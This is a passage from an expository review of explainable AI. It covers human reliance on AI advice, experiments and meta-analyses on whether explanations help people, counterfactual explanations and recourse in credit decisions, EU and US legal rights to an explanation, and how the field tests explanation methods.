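Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A person sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. Because the only options are yes and no, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. With explanations, the person accepts 90% of the right advice instead of 70%, but also 80% of the wrong advice instead of 50%.

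| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Cases decided correctly | 66 | 76 |
| Acceptance of right advice minus acceptance of wrong advice | 20 points | 10 points |

A company could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but accuracy rose because the person agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They now accept 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10, and the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice has halved. They also get fewer cases right than the AI alone, which gets 80 right.

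The number of correct decisions can also be written as:

correct decisions = 80 − right advice rejected + wrong advice rejected

That gives 80 − 24 + 10 = 66 without explanations and 80 − 8 + 4 = 76 with them. The person can beat the AI only if most of the advice they reject is wrong. In this example, only 10 of the 34 pieces of advice they rejected without explanations were wrong, and 4 of the 12 they rejected with them.

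The benefit also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right in only 50 cases and the person accepted advice at the same rates, they would get 35 + 25 = 60 cases right without explanations and 45 + 10 = 55 with them. Both conditions give the same number of correct cases when the AI is right 60% of the time. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look useful merely because it increases agreement with the AI.

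*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns for much the same reason against using agreement with the AI as the measure. It takes appropriate reliance to be people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. By that definition, the person's reliance became less appropriate even though they made more correct decisions.

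Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), they imagine two loan applicants with identical records and identical recommendations. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, accepting the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed their own judgment or the AI's according to which was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. By this standard, someone who cannot spot the AI's mistakes should accept all 100 recommendations.

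That is a fairer way to judge a person, but it is less useful for judging an explanation, because someone who accepts all advice has no use for explanations. An explanation meant to improve people's decisions has to help them tell right advice from wrong, so researchers still need to measure how often people accept each kind of advice.

### Experiments with prices, reviews and exam questions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that, like the lender's formula, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model used either two or eight inputs, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions,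 so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They understood it better, in other words. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-input model with hidden weights, although following it would have made them more accurate. They did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so their trust and their reliance came apart. (This small difference in confidence did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment.)

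The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weight that caused it was on their screens. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

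The weights seem to have given participants too much information, so they probably overlooked how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those then shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note saying that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

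*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, because any increase in agreement with a very accurate AI can look good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Each group had about 100 people, and participants earned a bonus for high accuracy.

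The most informative comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score (the model's estimated chance of being right, as a percentage) but no explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy, and people with confidence scores averaged 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw the words that LIME identified as most important averaged 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks, and explanations written by a human expert did not help either.

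On the beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer did worse when that answer was wrong and tended to do better when it was right, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. We would expect this from the worked example if the AI had moderate accuracy. People and AI can also do better together than either does alone, but in this experiment a single number was enough to achieve that.

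If people accept explanations without thinking about them, one solution is to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. It significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing explanations alone, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that cognitive forcing also made people accept less of the right advice. Participants in the 2021 study also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose the design users trusted most could easily choose the worst one.

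### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies of explainability and trust, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. It found a correlation of about 0.2. Squaring this gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

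Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations produce warranted trust. Atf and Lewis count both trust enforcement and trust empowerment as trust, so a study in which explanations made people trust a bad model would strengthen the correlation. They also write that they excluded qualitative research, but describe 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews. The correlation is still good evidence that explanations are far from the main influence on trust, but its exact value is less reliable.

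Two other meta-analyses are more relevant because they measured how well people did the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models, and uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies as they appear. Both give results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

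| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

Both analyses find that, on average, people do better with AI than alone, but the person and AI together do worse than whichever of them is better alone. The analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. The worked example shows the same pattern if the person would get fewer than 66 cases right without the AI.

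The 2024 analysis also found that when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination of the two beat either alone, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. If so, skill at the task does more to help people rely on the AI appropriately than an explanation of the model does.

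The analyses disagree about explanations. In 2024 the researchers found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and suggested that the field put less effort into studying them. In the 2026 results, gains over people working alone were significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Explanations may have become more useful, since a paragraph from a language model is easier to follow than a bar chart of attributions. But explanations that made people agree with everything the AI said would also produce larger gains if the AI was better than the people. Larger gains over whichever of the two did better alone would suggest that explanations improved people's judgement, but the researchers report no such advantage for explanations.

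The comparison is also between different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and do not claim that explanations caused the larger gains. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI did different parts of the task.

### Explanations and sources in a language model's answers

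Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

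Participants agreed with Theta at these rates. The last column is the average of their accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

| Answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
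| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave no sources, people agreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones, probably because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but this may be chance, because Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases. Adding sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

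Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave only an answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it also gave an explanation. Participants who saw an explanation were more confident in their final answers, averaging 5.47 out of 7 rather than 4.92, although their answers were wrong more often.

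Current language models are right much more than half of the time, and this changes which design is best. If Theta were right on 90% of questions and people accepted its answers at the same rates, they would get about 63% right with neither sources nor explanations, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Sources alone are better than both together only if Theta is right less than about 57% of the time. People would probably accept more answers from a better AI, so these figures are only illustrative, but all of them are well below the 90% that people would get by accepting every answer.

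Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for the reasons that support an answer, which need not describe how the model arrived at it. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its reasons as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this view, one of them because the model had been trained to write text that looks like an explanation. People's background in AI also affected how they interpreted explanations in the experiment with the stranded robots.

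### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. The person can then accept the AI's correct paths and solve only the mazes it got wrong. This can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

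Most explanations do not let a person check the AI system's answer. Highlighting the positive phrases in a film review shows why a model called the review positive, but the reviewer may have ended by condemning the film. A reader has to read the whole review to find out, so the explanation saves no time. Highlighting the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, however, is enough to confirm where he was born. Both explanations highlight text, so the method alone does not determine whether a person can check the answer.

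On this view, an explanation of a single decision does not have to be faithful to help someone make that decision. A path drawn by a separate program would still show the way out of the maze, even if the AI had found its answer in some other way. But that path would badly mislead a developer looking for faults in the AI.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people given explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, people given explanations did not. In the remaining three they did, but people also did so when shown only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the experiments' results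 were already available.

Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly argue that people are more likely to check an AI's answer, rather than simply accept it, when checking takes little effort and being right matters more to them. An explanation should therefore reduce acceptance of wrong answers only when checking it is much easier than doing the task. They suggest that many earlier experiments did not find a reduction because checking the explanation took about as much effort as the task itself.

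Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to choose which of four possible exits from a maze was correct. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation was a path that went through a wall.

- Highlighting the path reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes (50 × 50 squares), where solving the maze takes a lot of work. It made no clear difference in small mazes or medium ones, although the researchers had expected an effect in medium ones.
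- Describing the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than giving no explanation, because following the directions is hard work.
- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
- Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

In the fifth study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the mazes were harder. Together, the studies are good evidence against the idea that explanations inevitably make people accept wrong answers. But the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in its explanation, such as a path that crossed a wall. A SHAP explanation may show no such mistake, because its numbers can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the case.

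### Do people check?

The results from Kim and colleagues partly support both arguments. An explanation of a factual answer consists of more claims from the same AI, so reading it does not verify the answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while sources, which do allow verification, made them less likely to. People who opened a source spent longer on the question, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes for people who had sources but did not open them. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, and 189 of the 308 never opened a source, as one would expect from the cost-benefit argument.

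When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the real benefit of opening one could be smaller than this difference. People who had opened a source still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They still had to find the relevant fact and notice that it contradicted the AI.

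Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which makes them a harder test for both arguments. For example, Theta's answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil came with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Its answer that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs came with figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Readers could have rejected these answers without checking another source, but they agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

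The difference suggests that people do check answers when checking is easy, although it may partly reflect the choice of questions, since there were only three. The 69.7% figure is more troubling, because most people accepted the answer even though comparing 64 with 83 takes a few seconds. For people to notice a mistake, it apparently has to be obvious as well as easy to check, like the path that changed colour in the maze. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers.

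The 2026 meta-analysis cannot settle whether explanations help by letting people verify the AI's answer, because it compares experiments by whether the AI gave an explanation, not by whether people could use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld would expect the earlier finding that explanations made no overall difference if most of those explanations didn't let people check the answer. To test their argument properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to explanations that do or don't let them check the same answers, on tasks more realistic than mazes.

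For many important decisions, no explanation could let someone check the model's answer at the time. A loan officer cannot verify that an applicant will repay, because repayment depends partly on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the applicant will lose their job. The officer can check the inputs, such as the number of missed payments, against the applicant's bank records. This would catch a wrong refusal caused by a data error, but not one caused by a model that gives missed payments too much weight. To detect the second kind of error, the lender needs a record of how the model's past predictions turned out.

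## What explanation does a person affected by a decision need?

A lender can use a record of past predictions to check whether its model is reliable, but a refused applicant cannot learn from that record why the lender turned them down or what they can do about it. According to Wachter and colleagues, such a person may want an explanation to help them understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result in future.

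The lender refused the applicant who earns £25,000, has two missed payments on record and moved to their current address a year ago. To understand the refusal, they need to know which facts the lender used, that these gave a score of 0, and that the pass mark is 3. To contest it, they need evidence that the lender made a mistake or had no right to decide as it did. To get a loan next time, they need to know of a change they can make that will get them accepted. An applicant may still want this advice when the refusal was correct and there is nothing to contest, but they shouldn't have to change anything if the lender refused them by mistake.

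Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, whereas recourse aims to change a future decision. They separate both from the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, which experts can answer from its track record and documentation. Developers have to show that a model is reliable in general, but an applicant contesting a decision has to find the error in their own case, usually with much less information.

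### Finding something to contest

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote grant that the idea is attractive because counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, but they argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

Suppose the refused applicant missed only one payment, but a clerical error added a second. If the lender writes, "With £15,000 more income, we would have approved your loan," the statement is true but gives the applicant no reason to check the payment record. "With one fewer missed payment" is better, though the applicant might think the lender had counted one missed payment and wanted none. "With one missed payment instead of two" would expose the error because it gives the number the lender used. A plain list of the inputs would also expose it.

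Errors in computation are harder to find. Suppose a programmer mistypes the formula so that it subtracts 4 points for each missed payment instead of 3. Another applicant, who earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for three years, should score 6 − 6 + 3 = 3 and get the loan. The software calculates 6 − 8 + 3 = 1 and rejects the application. Its counterfactual explanation is that £10,000 more income would have been enough, which is correct for the faulty software. The applicant could check every input without finding the error.

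Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant with the clerical error could ask what would have happened with one missed payment, learn that the lender would have approved the application, and realise that one is the number of payments they actually missed. This would not help the applicant affected by the mistyped formula unless they also knew the correct formula. Limiting the number of questions would presumably make it harder to reconstruct a secret model from its answers.

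### Getting a different result next time

Counterfactuals suit recourse better, and Huang and Grote note that researchers have almost exclusively adopted them for this purpose. But the smallest change that would alter the output may be impossible to make. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of telling an applicant that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but might be able to cancel some credit cards.

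Even if an applicant can make the change a counterfactual describes, the lender may still refuse them. The lender would have approved the refused applicant with an income of £40,000. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays this much, but has to move to another city to take it. Their years at the address fall to zero, the score is 8 − 6 + 0 = 2, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was correct, but it assumed that only income would change. It also describes only the old decision, so it may no longer hold if the lender raises its pass mark while the applicant is looking for a job.

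An applicant can also misread a counterfactual when the model is complex. Someone who learns that £40,000 would have been enough will naturally assume that £45,000 would be too. This is true of the lender's formula, but a neural network could approve at £40,000, refuse at £45,000 and approve again at £50,000, because ordinary training does not prevent this. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) therefore argues that people's intuitive reading of a counterfactual can be wrong, and proposes giving each counterfactual an interpretation that holds for the model. The lender could, for example, add that any income between £40,000 and £44,000 would have led to approval if nothing else had changed.

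### Restricting advice to feasible changes

Research on recourse tries to avoid impossible advice by specifying in advance what a person can change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), by Ustun and others, deals with models like the lender's formula. If *x* is the applicant's current record and *a* is a set of changes to it, the task is to:

find the least costly *a* such that the model approves *x* + *a*, and *a* is feasible for this person

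Suppose the refused applicant's missed payments stay on record, their years at the address can rise by one each year, and their income can rise by at most £5,000 in the next few years. After one year, the best possible score is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, so the applicant has no recourse within that time. After two years, it is 6 − 6 + 3 = 3, which is enough. The lender could truthfully advise the applicant to get the £5,000 rise, stay at the same address and apply again in two years, provided it keeps the same formula and the applicant misses no more payments. This advice is less encouraging than "with one fewer missed payment", but the applicant can act on it.

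The paper also proves that everyone has recourse under a model of this kind if they can raise or lower, without limit, at least one input that affects the score. The lender's formula meets this condition if income is treated as unlimited, but that recourse can be of little practical use. Someone with ten missed payments and one year at their address would need an income of £160,000, since 32 − 30 + 1 = 3. To find out how many people it leaves without recourse, a lender has to set realistic limits on income.

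A single fixed fact can also remove all recourse. For example, a lender might give one point each for having a job, having savings and having paid every bill this year, subtract 1.5 points for a past bankruptcy, and require 3 points for approval. Someone who has been bankrupt can never score more than 1.5, so software that offered only feasible changes would have none to offer. If this person meets the other three conditions, the lender could still explain that "without the bankruptcy, we would have approved you". That gives them no advice, but it may be exactly what they need to argue that a permanent penalty is unfair.

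Huang and Grote cite two arguments for why recourse matters. According to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, people can plan their lives only if they understand how to avoid unfavourable decisions. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recourse should give people real options, so suggestions have to be feasible and varied enough to suit people with different amounts of time and money. The proofs don't show whether people who follow such suggestions later get their loans. A lender would have to test this by giving advice to real applicants and tracking the results when they reapplied.

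### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

European law gives some refused applicants a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or by the person's consent, they can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, part of the law's introductory text, also mentions an explanation of the decision, and academics argued for years over whether this created a right to one.

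The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused to give a woman (CK in the court papers) a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

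The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

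The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The ISO/IEC specification is looser because it allows a justification that played no part in the decision. Such a justification would almost certainly not be enough under the CJEU's reading.

The CJEU also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. However, according to the judgment, the right's main purpose is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision, and Huang and Grote find counterfactuals weak for that use. The GDPR partly makes up for this in a separate part of Article 15, which the CJEU noted gives people access to their data so that they can check it. The applicant with the clerical error could use that access to find the extra missed payment,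 even if the lender's counterfactual mentioned only income. The applicant affected by the mistyped formula would still have trouble.

The word "solely" limits the right, because many lenders have an employee who makes the final decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

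### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret entitled it to tell CK nothing more. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers, to check whether the company had treated her consistently. Disclosing all this would have revealed the company's method and possibly other people's data.

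The CJEU took a position between these. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion.

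If the invented lender wanted to keep its weights secret, the applicant might never see them, but an official could still compare the lender's explanation with the formula. This check helps protect people against unfaithful explanations. CK could tell that something was wrong because her good credit standing contradicted the refusal, but most people given a plausible false explanation have no such clue.

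The procedure can take a long time. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* describes an Italian case in which a woman applied for a Deutsche Bank loan through a Poste Italiane portal. She complained in January 2024 about how the bank had shared her financial details when it refused her, and the data protection authority adopted its decisions in October 2026. When one company takes the application and another makes the decision, the applicant also has to find out which one to ask.

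### Newer European rules

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a broader right than the GDPR does. Article 18(8) (discussed in detail by Górski) applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also express their view and ask for a review. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) describes how they work in France and stresses that a review does not oblige the lender to grant the loan.

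Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies to decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public services. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive provides the right. It is likely to matter more in hiring, for instance when a recruiter reads a model's ranking and then decides whom to interview.

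It is unclear how much force Article 86 has at the end of 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July, delayed most of the AI Act's rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify them as high-risk. It does not mention Article 86, whose starting date was 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore seems to apply already, but it depends on classification rules that do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that refuses a job applicant today would have a good argument that Article 86 does not require it to explain the decision.

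The GDPR may change too. In July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend it had been delayed by disagreement over its content.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has an older and more specific rule for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. The rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

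The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), addressed complex models in two circulars. In its announcement of the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that the agency would not accept a generic statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's own standards. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose reasons from the checklist on its sample forms when none of them accurately described the real reason.

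The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the duty remains because it comes from the statute. The withdrawal removed the regulator's official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining its decisions. A lender that tried this excuse now would still have to persuade a court that "specific reasons" allows it, which seems difficult. Some states are also adding broader rules. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions.

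### Which explanations would satisfy the law?

None of these laws names a technical method. The table compares them with three things the lender could send the refused applicant. The CJEU has commented on formulas and, more tentatively, on counterfactuals. The other entries are inferences from the wording of the rules, and courts could disagree.

| Rule | List of attributions | Counterfactual | Formula |
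|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Possibly, with a plain account of how the lender used the data | A court may accept it | Not if it is complex |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Partly: shows effects on the score | Partly: shows effects on the decision | Partly: shows the logic, if the applicant can follow it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not alone: describes the model, not its role in the decision | Not alone, for the same reason | Not alone, for the same reason |
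| US credit law | Yes, if the lender turns it into accurate, specific reasons | Doubtful: may name a minor reason | Not alone: gives no reasons for this refusal |

Attributions fit the American rule best because both single out the factors that counted against the applicant. But the reasons the lender reports depend on the reference it chooses. It would report all three inputs if the reference were the average applicant, but only missed payments if it were a row of zeros, even though the formula is the same and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. A counterfactual is riskier under this rule because "with £15,000 more income" would suggest that income was the problem, although missed payments took three times as many points off the applicant's score as income did, relative to the average applicant.

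The CJEU objected to complex formulas as explanations under the GDPR, but the lender's formula is simple enough for a letter to set out its three weights and the pass mark in a few plain sentences. Such a letter would probably satisfy the requirement, and the applicant with the mistyped formula could use it to discover the error. A lender that uses a neural network cannot write an equivalent letter.

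Górski argues that even an accurate technical explanation can be a "regulatory fiction", which formally complies with the law but does not help the consumer. He wants lenders to give a legal justification as well. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, to the extent necessary and proportionate. A refused applicant could argue that how long they have lived at an address is not a financial circumstance. The attributions would show that the lender used this information, and a counterfactual could show that the decision depended on it, but neither would show that the lender was entitled to use it.

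A lender can write a respectable justification after the fact for a decision it made on other grounds. Górski's proposal avoids this only if the lender has to justify the factors its model actually used, so the applicant still needs a faithful technical explanation. With both the justification and the explanation, the applicant could dispute the facts, the calculation or the lender's right to consider the address.

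## Do existing methods and tests serve these uses equally?

Brennen claimed in 2020 that existing tools served some uses of explanation better than others. The most direct way to check this would be to try the same methods on several uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined something similar in 2017, a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. Every cell needs its own experiment, so filling in the table would be very expensive. Researchers have instead counted which methods the field produces and how it tests them, which is weaker evidence but still informative.

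### What the field produces and measures

Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. (Their detailed results also include ICLR 2025.)

| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model | 76% |
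| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Run a user study | 11% |
| Give a formal definition of its aim | 11% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about them. The researchers answered a random sample of 25 of these questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would not change the conclusion that most papers propose new methods, but it could badly distort a figure as low as 11%. The figure for user studies is probably more accurate than that, because it is usually easy to tell whether a paper includes one, and the share was between 9% and 11% at all the conferences.

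Three-quarters of the papers claimed a concrete benefit, but only about one in nine ran a user study. The question about benefits listed debugging, improving a model's performance and finding spurious correlations as examples, all of which researchers can demonstrate without recruiting participants. They would need participants to show that an explanation helps a loan officer reject more bad advice or a refused applicant find a mistake in their record. The usual way of testing methods therefore suits developers' purposes much better than other people's.

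The choice of methods also favours people who can see inside the model. About 31% of the papers concerned concepts inside models, including work on sparse autoencoders, and 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, but refused applicants and many outside auditors can see only a model's outputs. Even developers' needs get uneven attention. Only about 2% of the papers were about tracing outputs to training examples, which is one of the few ways to find wrongly labelled records.

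Other counts also find that user studies are rare, but disagree about how rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but identified only 128 (0.7%) that tested an explanation on people. This share is almost certainly too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not for "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. An earlier review of 300 papers, which they cite, found that one in five tested explanations with users and one in three offered only anecdotes. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference, about a fifth had user studies. A tenth to a fifth is a more believable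 range than under 1%, and the share is higher in research on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out.

Some existing tests are poor. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants only whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously worse one.

### Three levels of testing

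Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels, which they call application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded.

In an application-grounded test, experts do the real task or part of it. Loan officers at the invented lender would review applications using the software's explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong refusals the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much explanations written by people help, as a baseline for the software's explanations.

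A human-grounded test uses lay people and a simplified task. Online workers might use an explanation to predict the applicant's score or to say what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan, or they might choose the better of two explanations. These tests cost less, and researchers can recruit many more participants.

In a functionally-grounded test, software scores an explanation without involving people, for example on how faithful it is or how few inputs it mentions. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, and grouped the measures into 41 types. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most suitable when experiments with people have already shown that the measure is a good substitute, though they also allow them for immature methods or where experiments would be unethical. However, most of the field has run only functionally-grounded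 tests, without the experiments that are supposed to support them.

### Why a good score may not carry over

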